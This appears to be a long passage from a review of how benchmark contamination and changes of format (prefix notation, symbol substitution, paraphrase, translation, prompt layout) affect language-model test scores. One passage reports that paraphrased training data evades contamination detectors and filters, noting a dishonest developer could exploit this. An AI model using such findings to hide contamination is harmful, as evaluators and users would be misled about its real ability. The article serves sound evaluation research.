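### When the model has to write it

A change of notation can also change which problems are hard. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* explored this with the number puzzle Countdown. One way to make a target of 24 from 8, 3, 8 and 3 is

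8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

This expression is "right-heavy", with one number to the left of the main operator and three to the right. A model writing it in infix has to commit to dividing 8 before it has written the divisor. A left-heavy expression, such as (8 × 3 − 4) ÷ 5, lets the model reach 20 before selecting the next operation. The report's running example, (3 + 4) × (10 − 2), is balanced, with two numbers on each side.

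The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts puzzles and gets a reward for correct answers. Among a 1.5-billion-parameter model's four-number answers with division as the main operator, 88% of balanced expressions were correct, compared with 77% of left-heavy ones and 61% of right-heavy ones. They attributed the difference between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions to the need to plan ahead.

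If the researchers are right, prefix notation should remove the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions. The two unbalanced expressions become div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))) and div(sub(mul(8, 3), 4), 5), and in both the model has to choose the main operator first. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles but told it to answer with these functions. Balanced expressions were still the easiest to learn, but the gap between the other two mostly disappeared.

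The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers show the prefix result only as a chart of progress during training. In infix, the 3-billion-parameter model had also ended up with almost no gap (77% against 76% for division, and 78% against 76% for subtraction), so the notation may have changed how quickly the model learned each shape more than its final performance. The model may also have planned in infix, since it could reason before answering and only its answer had to use the functions. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on finished infix solutions instead of by trial and error, it mastered right-heavy four-number expressions first, so the difficulty of a shape seems to depend on the training as well as the notation.

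Still, the experiment is a reason to distrust a single average, because a model could score the same overall in infix and prefix while doing better on some problems and worse on others. An evaluator who compares the two formats should at least check whether the changes in accuracy are concentrated in expressions of a certain shape.

### Generating in prefix and testing in infix

Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a program to generate algebra problems in prefix notation but showed them to models in infix. To find out why models fail at algebra, they varied nine sources of difficulty one at a time, including nesting depth, the number of intermediate results to remember and the size of the numbers. A computer algebra system verified each problem, and another step then converted it to infix, so that "mul add 3 2 sub 6 5" became (3 + 2) * (6 - 5).

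The researchers generated problems in prefix notation because the depth, branching and length of an expression are easy to read off from the sequence of symbols. They switched to infix for testing because people normally write algebra that way and because it splits into tokens more consistently across models. They did not choose prefix to avoid contamination; the program could generate new problems whenever they needed them.

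Converting the problems from prefix to infix notation makes the failures easier to interpret. One set of problems involved adding many small products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven models solved every problem with up to 12 products, but each model's accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30 products. In prefix, a sum of 30 products could have opened with 29 plus signs, and it would have been unclear whether the models had lost track of the products or the plus signs.

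Patil and colleagues also found a likely case of recall that prefix notation would not have prevented. When they compared operators on Qwen2.5-7B, the model got every natural logarithm right, though these should have been fairly hard. They suspect it had memorized standard results such as ln(1) = 0. Prefix notation would barely change ln(1), since the operator already comes first.

### Adding with letters instead of digits

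Prefix notation keeps the digits and moves the operator. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* instead leaves + between the two numbers and replaces the ten digits with arbitrary symbols. In one version, d stands for 1, a for 2, e for 6 and c for 9, so 1996 + 126 becomes dcce + dae, and the answer, 2122, becomes adaa.

Accuracy fell sharply even though the models did not have to work out the code themselves. The prompt included the sums of the symbols, instructions for adding column by column and carrying, and two worked examples.

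| Model | Ordinary digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.16% | 55.99% |

The paper's abstract gives accuracy on symbols as 7.5% or lower, but several models in its results scored higher. The paper concludes that models add by matching familiar patterns instead of applying a rule. Memorized sums probably contribute to the high scores on ordinary digits. But the low scores on symbols don't show that the models had no grasp of the rule, because many of the numbers were very long and one mistake in any column makes the whole answer wrong.

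We can check this against a follow-up test of Qwen2.5-7B that gives accuracy by length. The third column of the table below shows what a model would score if it got each digit column right 75% of the time, calculated at the middle length in each row.

| Digits in each number | Accuracy with symbols | Expected at 75% per column | Accuracy with ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 56% | 85.1% |
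| 4–6 | 24.3% | 24% | 79.0% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 10% | 73.6% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 4% | 72.3% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 68.4% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 60.2% |

The fit is close for such a crude calculation. A model that followed the column method but made a mistake in about one column in four would produce about this pattern. The exact levels are less certain, because they are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where the same model scores only 0.58% overall.

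The two prompts also differed in their instructions. The prompt for ordinary digits only asked the model to think step by step, while the one for symbols prescribed a method. When the researchers prescribed a similar method for ordinary digits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at carrying, as graded by another model, fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%. Some of the drop with symbols may therefore come from the instructions. A fairer comparison would use the same instructions in both versions.

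Scores fell less for models trained more on extended reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B scored 4% on symbols, while a Llama model of the same size trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 27%. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

The researchers also tried swapping the digits' meanings instead of using new symbols. Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3% of the shortest sums right this way, compared with 55.4% with new symbols. A familiar character with the wrong meaning was apparently much harder than an unfamiliar one. Prefix notation avoids this problem, since 3 still means three and + still means plus.

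### Why contamination is seldom the reason

Evaluations that chose prefix notation specifically to limit contamination are hard to find. Some little-known ones may exist, but the better-known uses of the notation have other purposes. Suau and colleagues wanted problems free of contamination, but they got them by generating new expressions. The addition study relied on long numbers, which form far too many pairs to memorize.

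Prefix notation applies only to questions already written in symbols, and those are usually the easiest to replace with new ones. Word problems are harder to replace, but they have no prefix form. Converting the question about Janet's ducks would mean giving the model × − − 16 3 4 2, which leaves only the arithmetic to do. Prefix notation is most likely to be useful for a fixed set of symbolic problems that would be hard to replace, such as integrals or equations that experts chose by hand.

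## Whether rewriting a leaked question blocks recall of its answer

A reasoning model can undo a change of format by rewriting the question in its chain of thought. Given the prefix expression × + 3 4 − 10 2, it may start by writing (3 + 4) × (10 − 2). Because a language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own output, it then continues much as if the evaluator had asked the question in infix. If 56 followed the infix expression in the training data, the model can now recall 56 instead of calculating it.

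A model may also connect the two versions of a question without writing anything. Its training can lead it to process them in similar ways, just as a bilingual person may remember a fact but not the language they read it in. Rewriting also usually leaves some clues to the original question. The prefix version has the same four numbers in the same order as the infix version, and a French translation of the question about Janet's ducks still mentions 16 eggs and a price of $2. Renaming a problem's variables leaves similar clues.

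A model trained on one version of a question may do better on another version because it recalls the answer or because it has had practice. Experiments that train and test models this way need to separate the two effects, but not all of them do.

### Training on reworded questions

In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on paraphrases of the GSM8K test raised its score nearly as much as training on the test itself, which took it to 100%. They also tried something closer to a change of format by translating HumanEval, which asks for functions in Python, into the programming language C. CodeLlama 13B, a version of Llama 2 for programming, originally solved 36.0% of HumanEval's problems. Training on reworded Python versions raised this to 81.1%, while training on the C translations raised it to only 48.2%.

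Every test problem was in the training data in some form, so these results don't show how much of each gain came from recall and how much from practice. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used a design that can separate the two. Five models were trained on a mixture of ordinary instructions and half the questions from four benchmarks. Some models got the original wording and others got paraphrases by GPT-4. For comparison, the same models were also trained without any test questions. The table shows the average gain over these comparison models, in percentage points, when each leaked question appeared five times.

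| Wording in training | Gain on the leaked half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 9 |
| Paraphrased | 13 | 7 |

The models never saw the other half of the questions, so their gain on that half can't come from recall of those questions. Subtracting that gain leaves about 26 points of recall from the original wording and 6 from the paraphrases, or 11 and 3 when each question appeared only once. Changing the wording therefore removed about three-quarters of the recall, and much of the gain that looked like memory of the paraphrases came from practice.

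Evaluators usually face the opposite situation, in which the original question has leaked and the test rewords it. Dekoninck and colleagues also tested this, and rewording helped less. Models that had seen the original questions five times still scored about 25 points higher than the comparison models on a reworded version of the leaked half. The two sets of paraphrases came from different instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

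The paper mainly aimed to show that paraphrasing hides contamination from detectors, which are programs that use a model's behavior to estimate whether it has seen a question. The researchers set seven detectors to wrongly flag 5% of unseen questions. The best detector caught 40% of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had seen five times in the original wording. None caught more than 7.5% of those the model had seen as paraphrases, little better than guessing. A dishonest developer could exploit this. Filters on the training data also perform poorly. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran the standard filters together on the variants they had found in Olmo 3's data, the filters removed 11% of the variants of CodeForces problems and 0.6% of those of MBPP problems.

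### Recall across languages

A model can recall an answer even when translation has changed almost every word of the question. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* describes training Llama 3 8B on translations of MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, until it had memorized them. Its score on the English original rose from 42% to 95% after training on French and to 82% after training on Korean, compared with 98% after training on the English version itself. On MMLU, a mostly factual test, the score rose from 64% to 81% after training on Spanish but only to 66% after Japanese. Memorization generally carried over to English better from European languages than from Asian ones. The paper suggests that this is because European languages share more word fragments with English, or perhaps a "more similar conceptual space".

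That training was deliberately excessive, but lighter exposure has a similar effect. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, researchers gave four small models increasing amounts of MMLU in Arabic, and all four improved on the English version. Mistral 7B improved most, from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B least, from 55.3% to 58.1%.

In both experiments, the leak was in translation and the test was in English. The reverse case, where the leak is in English and the test is translated, matters more to an evaluator, and recall works there too. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* cites evidence that models can recall memorized English text when prompted in other languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models contaminated with an English dataset score higher on its translations. Published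 translations can also leak. The 2026 paper reports signs of contamination in 45.5% of the model-language combinations it checked for MGSM, the multilingual arithmetic test.

### A controlled test of 20 rewritings

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 20 ways of rewriting a leaked test. Sixteen keep the meaning of the questions, for example by adding typos, substituting synonyms, reordering the answer options, translating into Chinese or French, or combining such changes. In the other four, GPT-4o writes a new question based on the old one. The researchers used five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, ARC Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and RepliQA (questions about documents that describe fictional people, places and events).

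The researchers needed models that had not already seen these tests, so they ran three detectors on 14 candidates. One detector hides a wrong answer option and asks the model to fill it in, which a model should rarely manage if it hasn't seen the question. Qwen2.5 3B did this so well on ARC Challenge that the researchers dropped it. They also dropped three other models, leaving ten with between 3 and 34 billion parameters. This check was unusually thorough, but Dekoninck and colleagues' results suggest that it could easily have missed models trained on paraphrases of the questions. RepliQA is the safest of the five benchmarks from such exposure because it came out only in December 2024 and its facts are invented.

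The researchers then contaminated the models on purpose. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of each test question with 20,000 unrelated training examples and trained each model on the mixture once. Even this mild mixture was about a tenth to a sixth test questions. For intensive contamination, they trained each model three times on the test alone. Both methods trained each model on every question three times.

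On RepliQA, mild contamination raised Yi-1.5 34B's score by 83 points but Falcon3 10B's by less than one. The published results for each way of rewriting the questions are averages over all ten models, including some that had little to recall.

### How fidelity and contamination resistance work

Equal scores can come from different sets of correct answers, so Sun and colleagues compared results question by question, using two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the question is rewritten. Contamination resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

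Write *M* for the clean model, *M\** for the same model after contamination, *D* for the original test and *D′* for the rewritten one. *R*(*M*, *D*) is the list of the model's results on the test, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. *H* is the share of positions at which two lists differ. Then

Fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D′*))

Resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D′*), *R*(*M\**, *D′*))

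Here are some made-up results on ten questions.

| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Clean, rewritten | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Contaminated, rewritten | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Contaminated, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

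The clean model scores 6 on both versions, but its results differ on questions 6 and 7, so fidelity is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. On the rewritten test, contamination changes the results for questions 5, 8 and 9, so resistance is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. An unchanged test always has a fidelity of 1. Its resistance in this example is also 0.7, because contamination changes the results for questions 7, 8 and 9.

Contamination raised the score by three on the original test but by only one on the rewritten test. Resistance shows no improvement from the rewriting because it counts an answer the model lost (question 5) the same way as one it gained.

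### More resistance usually meant less fidelity

The next table gives some of Sun and colleagues' results under mild contamination. The "heavy combination" adds background to the question and rewords it. If the question has answer options, the combination also rewords and reorders them and adds a wrong one.

| Version of the test | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | GSM8K fidelity | GSM8K resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
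|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.864 | 0.748 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| French | 0.801 | 0.888 | 0.766 | 0.739 | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Heavy combination | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.790 | 0.762 | 0.957 | 0.871 |
| New question requiring analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | – | – | – | – |

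On MMLU, substituting synonyms changed few of the clean models' results but barely raised resistance. The heavy combination raised resistance by only 0.019 and changed the clean models' results on nearly a third of the questions. New questions were much more resistant, but their fidelity was about as low as the heavy combination's. Sometimes fidelity fell because the rewriting had spoiled a question. For example, the heavy combination turned TruthfulQA's "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

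The paper's main result is that none of the 16 rewritings that keep the meaning was significantly more resistant than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. This standard is strict, because a rewriting failed if even one benchmark showed no clear improvement. Heavier rewritings still did significantly better on some benchmarks, including MMLU and RepliQA. ARC Challenge left little room for improvement, since its resistance was 0.923 without any rewriting. In the conference version, Sun and colleagues limit the claim to the rewritings that keep the meaning. The four methods that generate new questions beat the unchanged test on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them.

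*LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes building protection into a dataset before release instead of rewriting questions after they leak.

### Why translation helped on RepliQA but not on GSM8K

Translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance on RepliQA from 0.709 to 0.966 but left it at about 0.75 on GSM8K. The explanations below are inferences from the published figures.

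RepliQA comes close to measuring recall alone. The published prompt includes only the question, so the models apparently had to answer without the documents that contain the facts. Before contamination, they must have done very badly. Yi-1.5 34B, for example, gained 93 points under intensive contamination, so it can't have scored more than 7% before. Nearly all the correct answers after contamination were therefore recalled, and few of them remained correct after translation.

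Recall on RepliQA also fell as the wording moved further from the original. Resistance was 0.710 after translation into Chinese and back, which changes the wording little. It was 0.773 with synonyms, 0.871 with the heavy combination and 0.954 in French. Most names presumably look the same in French as in English, so blocking recall did not require a new script. These results are good evidence for the weaker form of the premise, that recall becomes less likely as the question looks less familiar.

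On GSM8K, many of the changes in results can't have been recall. The resistance figure and the average rise in accuracy together imply that, on the unchanged test, mild contamination turned about 18% of results from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, compared with about 28% and 1% on RepliQA. Seeing the answers in training can't explain the new wrong answers. Retraining probably made the models fail some questions they could only just solve before, and presumably made them get others right by chance. This would also explain why GSM8K's resistance stayed between 0.739 and 0.768 however the researchers changed the wording.

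Practice may account for more of the gains. A model that trains on 1,319 arithmetic problems may get better at arithmetic in any language. It may also learn to put its final answer after the marker that the scoring program looks for. Vicuna 7B, one of the older models, gained 37 points on GSM8K, perhaps partly for both reasons.

Some recall may also have survived the translation of GSM8K, because its answers are numbers and a Chinese question can keep the same digits as the English one. That would fit the results on MathQA, where translated leaks greatly raised English scores. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports a comparable effect in machine translation, where memorizing a text in the target language can improve a model's scores when it translates from many other languages. The models could also write out their working on GSM8K, which allowed them to restate the problem in English.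 They couldn't do this on the multiple-choice tests, where the researchers took the option that the model rated most likely.

We can't tell from the averages how much each of these causes contributed. The RepliQA result is much clearer evidence about recall, because neither practice nor skill could have produced the answers.

### Noise, format cost and practice

Both measures count every changed result as meaningful, but small models' answers are often unstable. Reordering the answer options on MMLU, which leaves the questions as hard as before, lowered fidelity to 0.814. If a model guesses at random among four options on both versions of a test, it will be right both times on 1/16 of the questions and wrong both times on 9/16, for a fidelity of 0.625. The fidelity of 0.761 for MMLU in Chinese therefore reflects a good deal of guessing as well as any effect of the translation.

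Fidelity also falls when a model reads the new format badly. Even a perfect Chinese translation will have low fidelity for a model with poor Chinese. An evaluator needs to know whether fidelity fell because the model struggles with the format or because the rewriting introduced a mistake, since only a mistake is a reason to throw the question out.

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, point out that a model that takes the same test twice may get a question right once and wrong the other time. They prefer to sample many answers to each question and estimate the probability *p* that the model solves it. Two independent attempts have the same result with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* were 0.85 for every question, this would be 0.745, and the model would have a resistance of about 0.75, close to the GSM8K figure, without any contamination. Even if the software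 always picks the model's most likely answer, any retraining can change whether the model gets a borderline question right. Sun and colleagues could have measured this effect by also training the models on the 20,000 unrelated examples alone.

Hou and colleagues also point out that, on questions the clean model almost never solves, a method that simply makes a model fail will appear to restore its true performance. They are discussing methods that alter how a model generates its answers, but the same problem applies to rewriting. Replacing every RepliQA question with gibberish would give a fidelity well above 0.9 and a resistance near 1. The high scores for translated RepliQA show that translation blocked recall, but not that a translated test can still measure ability. Hou and colleagues suggest grouping questions by how often the clean model solves them, so that the ones it almost never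 solves can't dominate the average.

Low resistance can also reflect real learning. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the MuSR puzzles, its accuracy rose by more than 21 points on both halves, much as it had with variants. A resistance test on the leaked puzzles would probably have shown low resistance even if the rewriting had blocked recall completely, because the model had become better at that kind of puzzle. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the leaked half and 6.5 on the other half, although Olmo 3 had already seen many of the questions in that other half during its original training. A researcher who leaks only half the test can subtract the gain on the other half. Dekoninck and colleagues' results allow this, but Sun and colleagues' don't, because they leaked each test in full.

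### From translation to prefix notation

None of the 20 rewritings used symbolic notation, so the results only partly apply to prefix arithmetic. A prefix expression can keep the original's numbers and answer, as GSM8K in Chinese does, and the larger Qwen3 models can usually turn prefix back into infix. Both facts suggest that recall would survive more often than it did on RepliQA. But a model may be less likely to recognize a particular arithmetic expression than a particular word problem, even in infix, because short expressions look much alike and have no names or story that might identify them.

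All ten models in Sun and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, and none wrote a long chain of thought before answering. A current reasoning model could translate a Chinese RepliQA question into English before answering it, so even the protection that translation gave might not hold.

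## How difficulty with the format can look like missing ability

Even if rewriting a question completely prevents recall, a model can do badly in the new format for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. To get × + 3 4 − 10 2 right, it has to work out which numbers belong to which operator, do the arithmetic, and give the answer in a form that the scoring program accepts. A model that can do the arithmetic can still fail at the first or last step and get the same zero as a model that can't.

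### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals face a similar problem, because their subjects can't explain what they know. These psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a subject knows, from performance, which is what the subject does when prompted to show that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, which helps explain why native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" although they know the right form. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies it to AI, mainly to image recognition.

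Babies have poor motor control, so the fact that they drop their favorite toys is weak evidence about whether they know that objects fall. Psychologists tested this knowledge in a way that required no skill with the hands. They showed babies one object resting on a surface and another apparently floating in the air. The babies looked longer at the floating one, which suggested that they knew about gravity.

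Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that the ability itself was missing.

So to find out whether a strange notation caused a model's errors, someone has to remove or simplify the notation and see whether the errors go away. Whether the notation counts as an obstacle also depends on the claim being tested. As Firestone notes, an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin really does lack the relevant knowledge. A model that can't read prefix notation lacks knowledge of that notation, but it may still know arithmetic.

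### Demands that have nothing to do with the ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use the term "task demands" for the parts of a test that are challenging but unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. They distinguish these demands from difficulty. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, while presenting the same sums as word problems or pictures changes its task demands. By this definition, prefix notation is a task demand in an arithmetic test.

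Hu and Frank tested four abilities in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability. In one kind of question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. For the more demanding method, the model had to write the answer, while for the less demanding one, they checked whether it rated the correct answer as more likely than the tempting one. To test word prediction, they used the less demanding method of measuring the probability the model gave to the next word, and the more demanding one of asking it in English which word was most likely to come next.

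Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. The effect of size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, but not for problems like the one about the coat. The gap also shrank as one model, OLMo 7B, was trained.

Some of the gap in scores between writing an answer and choosing one comes from guessing, because a model that knows nothing can choose correctly by luck but will rarely write the correct answer. The grammar test avoids this problem, since guessing scores 50% with either method. On that test, the effect of model size was only just significant (p = 0.046).

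Recall may also explain some of the performance gap that seems to come from the extra demand of the English question. The word-prediction passages were public before any of the models finished training. Hu and Frank didn't expect contamination to favor one method over the other, but it might have. A model that has memorized a passage can simply continue it, but the English question puts a label between the passage and the answer, which could disrupt recall.

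### One drop, several explanations

A slightly fuller model than the earlier formula shows how many explanations can fit the same two scores. Let *r* be the chance that a model recalls the answer to a question, and *s* the chance that it solves the question when it doesn't recall the answer. (In the earlier formula, *s* stood for recall that survives the rewriting.) Let *d* be the chance that the model copes with the format, which means reading the question correctly and giving a usable answer. If *d* is 1 in the familiar format, the score there is

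*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*.

With *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.6, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. In the new format, recall may fall to some lower value *r′*, and the model has to cope with the format before it can either recall or solve anything. The new score is

*d* × [*r′* + (1 − *r′*)*s*].

Suppose the new score is 0.60. If recall is gone and the model reads the format perfectly, the score is *s*, which is 0.60. If recall is intact and *d* is 5/6, the score is 5/6 × 0.72, which is also 0.60. An evaluator who doesn't know *r* and *s* has even more possibilities to consider.

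| Explanation | Recall, usual format (*r*) | Recall, new format (*r′*) | Solving (*s*) | Coping with the format (*d*) | Usual score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall gone, reading perfect | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Half of recall left | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 10/11 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Recall intact | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5/6 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Never any recall | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 5/6 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
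| More recall, all of it intact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 5/6 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The model's real ability could be anywhere from 44% to 72% in these examples. In the second and third rows, the new score matches the model's ability only by coincidence, because the surviving recall raises the score by exactly as much as the format lowers it.

The calculation assumes that a model gets every misread question wrong. On a test with four options, it would still guess right a quarter of the time, and *d* would have to be about 0.74 instead of 5/6 to produce the same drop with recall intact. The calculation also assumes that recall depends on reading the question properly. If a model can recognize a leaked question from its numbers alone, misreading might affect only the questions it has to solve, and *d* would be about 0.71. Finally, a model may misread mostly long expressions that it would have got wrong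 anyway, so misreading would lower its score less.

Difficulty with the format also distorts comparisons between models. Take two models that both have *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.6, and a format that blocks all recall. If the first model reads the format perfectly, its score falls by 12 points. If the second has a *d* of 0.8, its score falls by 24 points, to 0.48. An evaluator who measured contamination by the size of the drop would think the second model was twice as contaminated as the first. If Hu and Frank are right that extra demands affect weaker models more, this error will usually make the weaker model look more contaminated than it is.

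The evaluator needs a separate estimate of *d*, for instance from testing the model on new questions in both formats. Studies of much smaller prompt changes give a rough idea of how much *d* can vary.

### How far harmless changes move scores

In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured the effect of prompt changes that would not matter to a human reader, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the wording of each prompt and varied only its formatting, such as the spacing, the capitals in labels like "Answer", the punctuation after those labels and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they tested ten randomly chosen formats and recorded the accuracy gap between the best and the worst.

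The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points across all models and settings. The largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In a separate test with more formats, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The gaps persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and training to follow instructions. The difference between two formats picked at random would usually be smaller.

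Different models did well with different formats, so using one format for all of them doesn't make a comparison fair. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least two points in another.

In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) made larger changes, laying out entire prompts as plain text, Markdown, YAML or JSON. On MMLU, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. A later version of GPT-4 did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2% compared with 73.9% for JSON.

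An earlier version of GPT-4 solved 76% of the programming problems in HumanEval when the prompt was in plain text but only 22% when it was in JSON. When He and colleagues looked at the outputs, they found that with JSON the model usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing any code. An evaluator who saw only the two scores might have suspected instead that the model had memorized the problems in their usual layout. JSON is also an extremely common format, so a format doesn't have to be rare to lower a model's score.

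*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) later combined many small changes. It took 7,800 multiple-choice questions and varied the instructions, the labels and order of the options, the punctuation between them and the number of worked examples, which gave over 6,500 possible versions of each question. It collected about 250 million answers from five open models, none with more than about 8 billion active parameters. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, accuracy for one OLMo model ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt.

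Misreading alone can't produce a range like that. HellaSwag has four options, so a model that understood nothing would still score about 25% by guessing. One ordering of the options put the correct answer first in every question. If the correct answer was always in the same place, a model that strongly favored one position would score close to 100% or close to 0%, regardless of its ability. The extremes probably reflect this position bias more than the model's understanding of the format.

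Habba and colleagues also found questions that a model got wrong in every version, and they suggest treating these as inherently hard for that model. This is a sensible way to separate ability from the effects of format, since thousands of different layouts are unlikely to all prevent a capable model from answering. But every version was a multiple-choice question in English, so this method would not detect a difficulty with multiple choice itself.

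### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four open models questions from seven benchmarks in five layouts, which differed mainly in how the model had to present its answer. The index is the difference between a model's accuracy in its best and worst layouts. Mehta also recorded how often the scoring program could extract an answer.

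| Model | Average gap in accuracy | Average gap in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 points | 74 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22 points | 28 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2 points | 0.3 points |

Phi-4 did worst when the prompt asked for only a JSON object. It started 85% of its answers with the marks that open a block of code, which the instructions prohibited. The program could read only 2.8% of the answers and scored 0.7% as correct. In the model above, *d* was below 0.03, although Phi-4 may have understood nearly every question.

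The set-up probably exaggerated the problem. Mehta limited each answer to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a model that begins with code marks or an explanation. One of the five layouts even required the model to write out its reasoning first. The study also includes only four models, which differ in both size and design, so it can't show that size made Qwen2.5 72B so steady.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much the scoring method matters. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and scored the results in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. With that method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged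 the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues found that scores were about as steady across prompt formats when a program that recognizes equivalent expressions graded the answers as when an AI judge did. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored their models by the probabilities of the options, so some of the large gaps they found between formats may also reflect the scoring. It's hard to say how much, because their models were older.

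A model's average score can stay steady across templates while its results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the questions from ARC Challenge, 68% from MATH and only 52% from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues see this as further evidence that templates matter little, which is fair for average scores. Small effects add up across 12 templates. If each template independently changed the verdict on 5% of questions, only 54% would have the same verdict throughout. But such changes still lower a question-level measure like Sun and colleagues' fidelity.

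Models can lose points because of how they write their answers, and evaluators can prevent much of this loss by scoring more carefully. For example, an arithmetic test in prefix notation can accept the answer as a plain number anywhere in the response. Any remaining loss should then come mostly from difficulty reading the question, which better scoring can't fix.

### How large the effect is in frontier models

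Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, provide some of the most recent figures for leading commercial models. They altered existing benchmarks in four ways: making word-level changes such as typos, missing words and extra spaces; surrounding the prompt with padding such as quotation marks or blank lines; adding context such as personas and emotional phrases; and paraphrasing. A language model and human experts checked samples of the altered questions and judged that 99.8% of them still had all the information needed for an answer.

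The table shows how many points each model lost with the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

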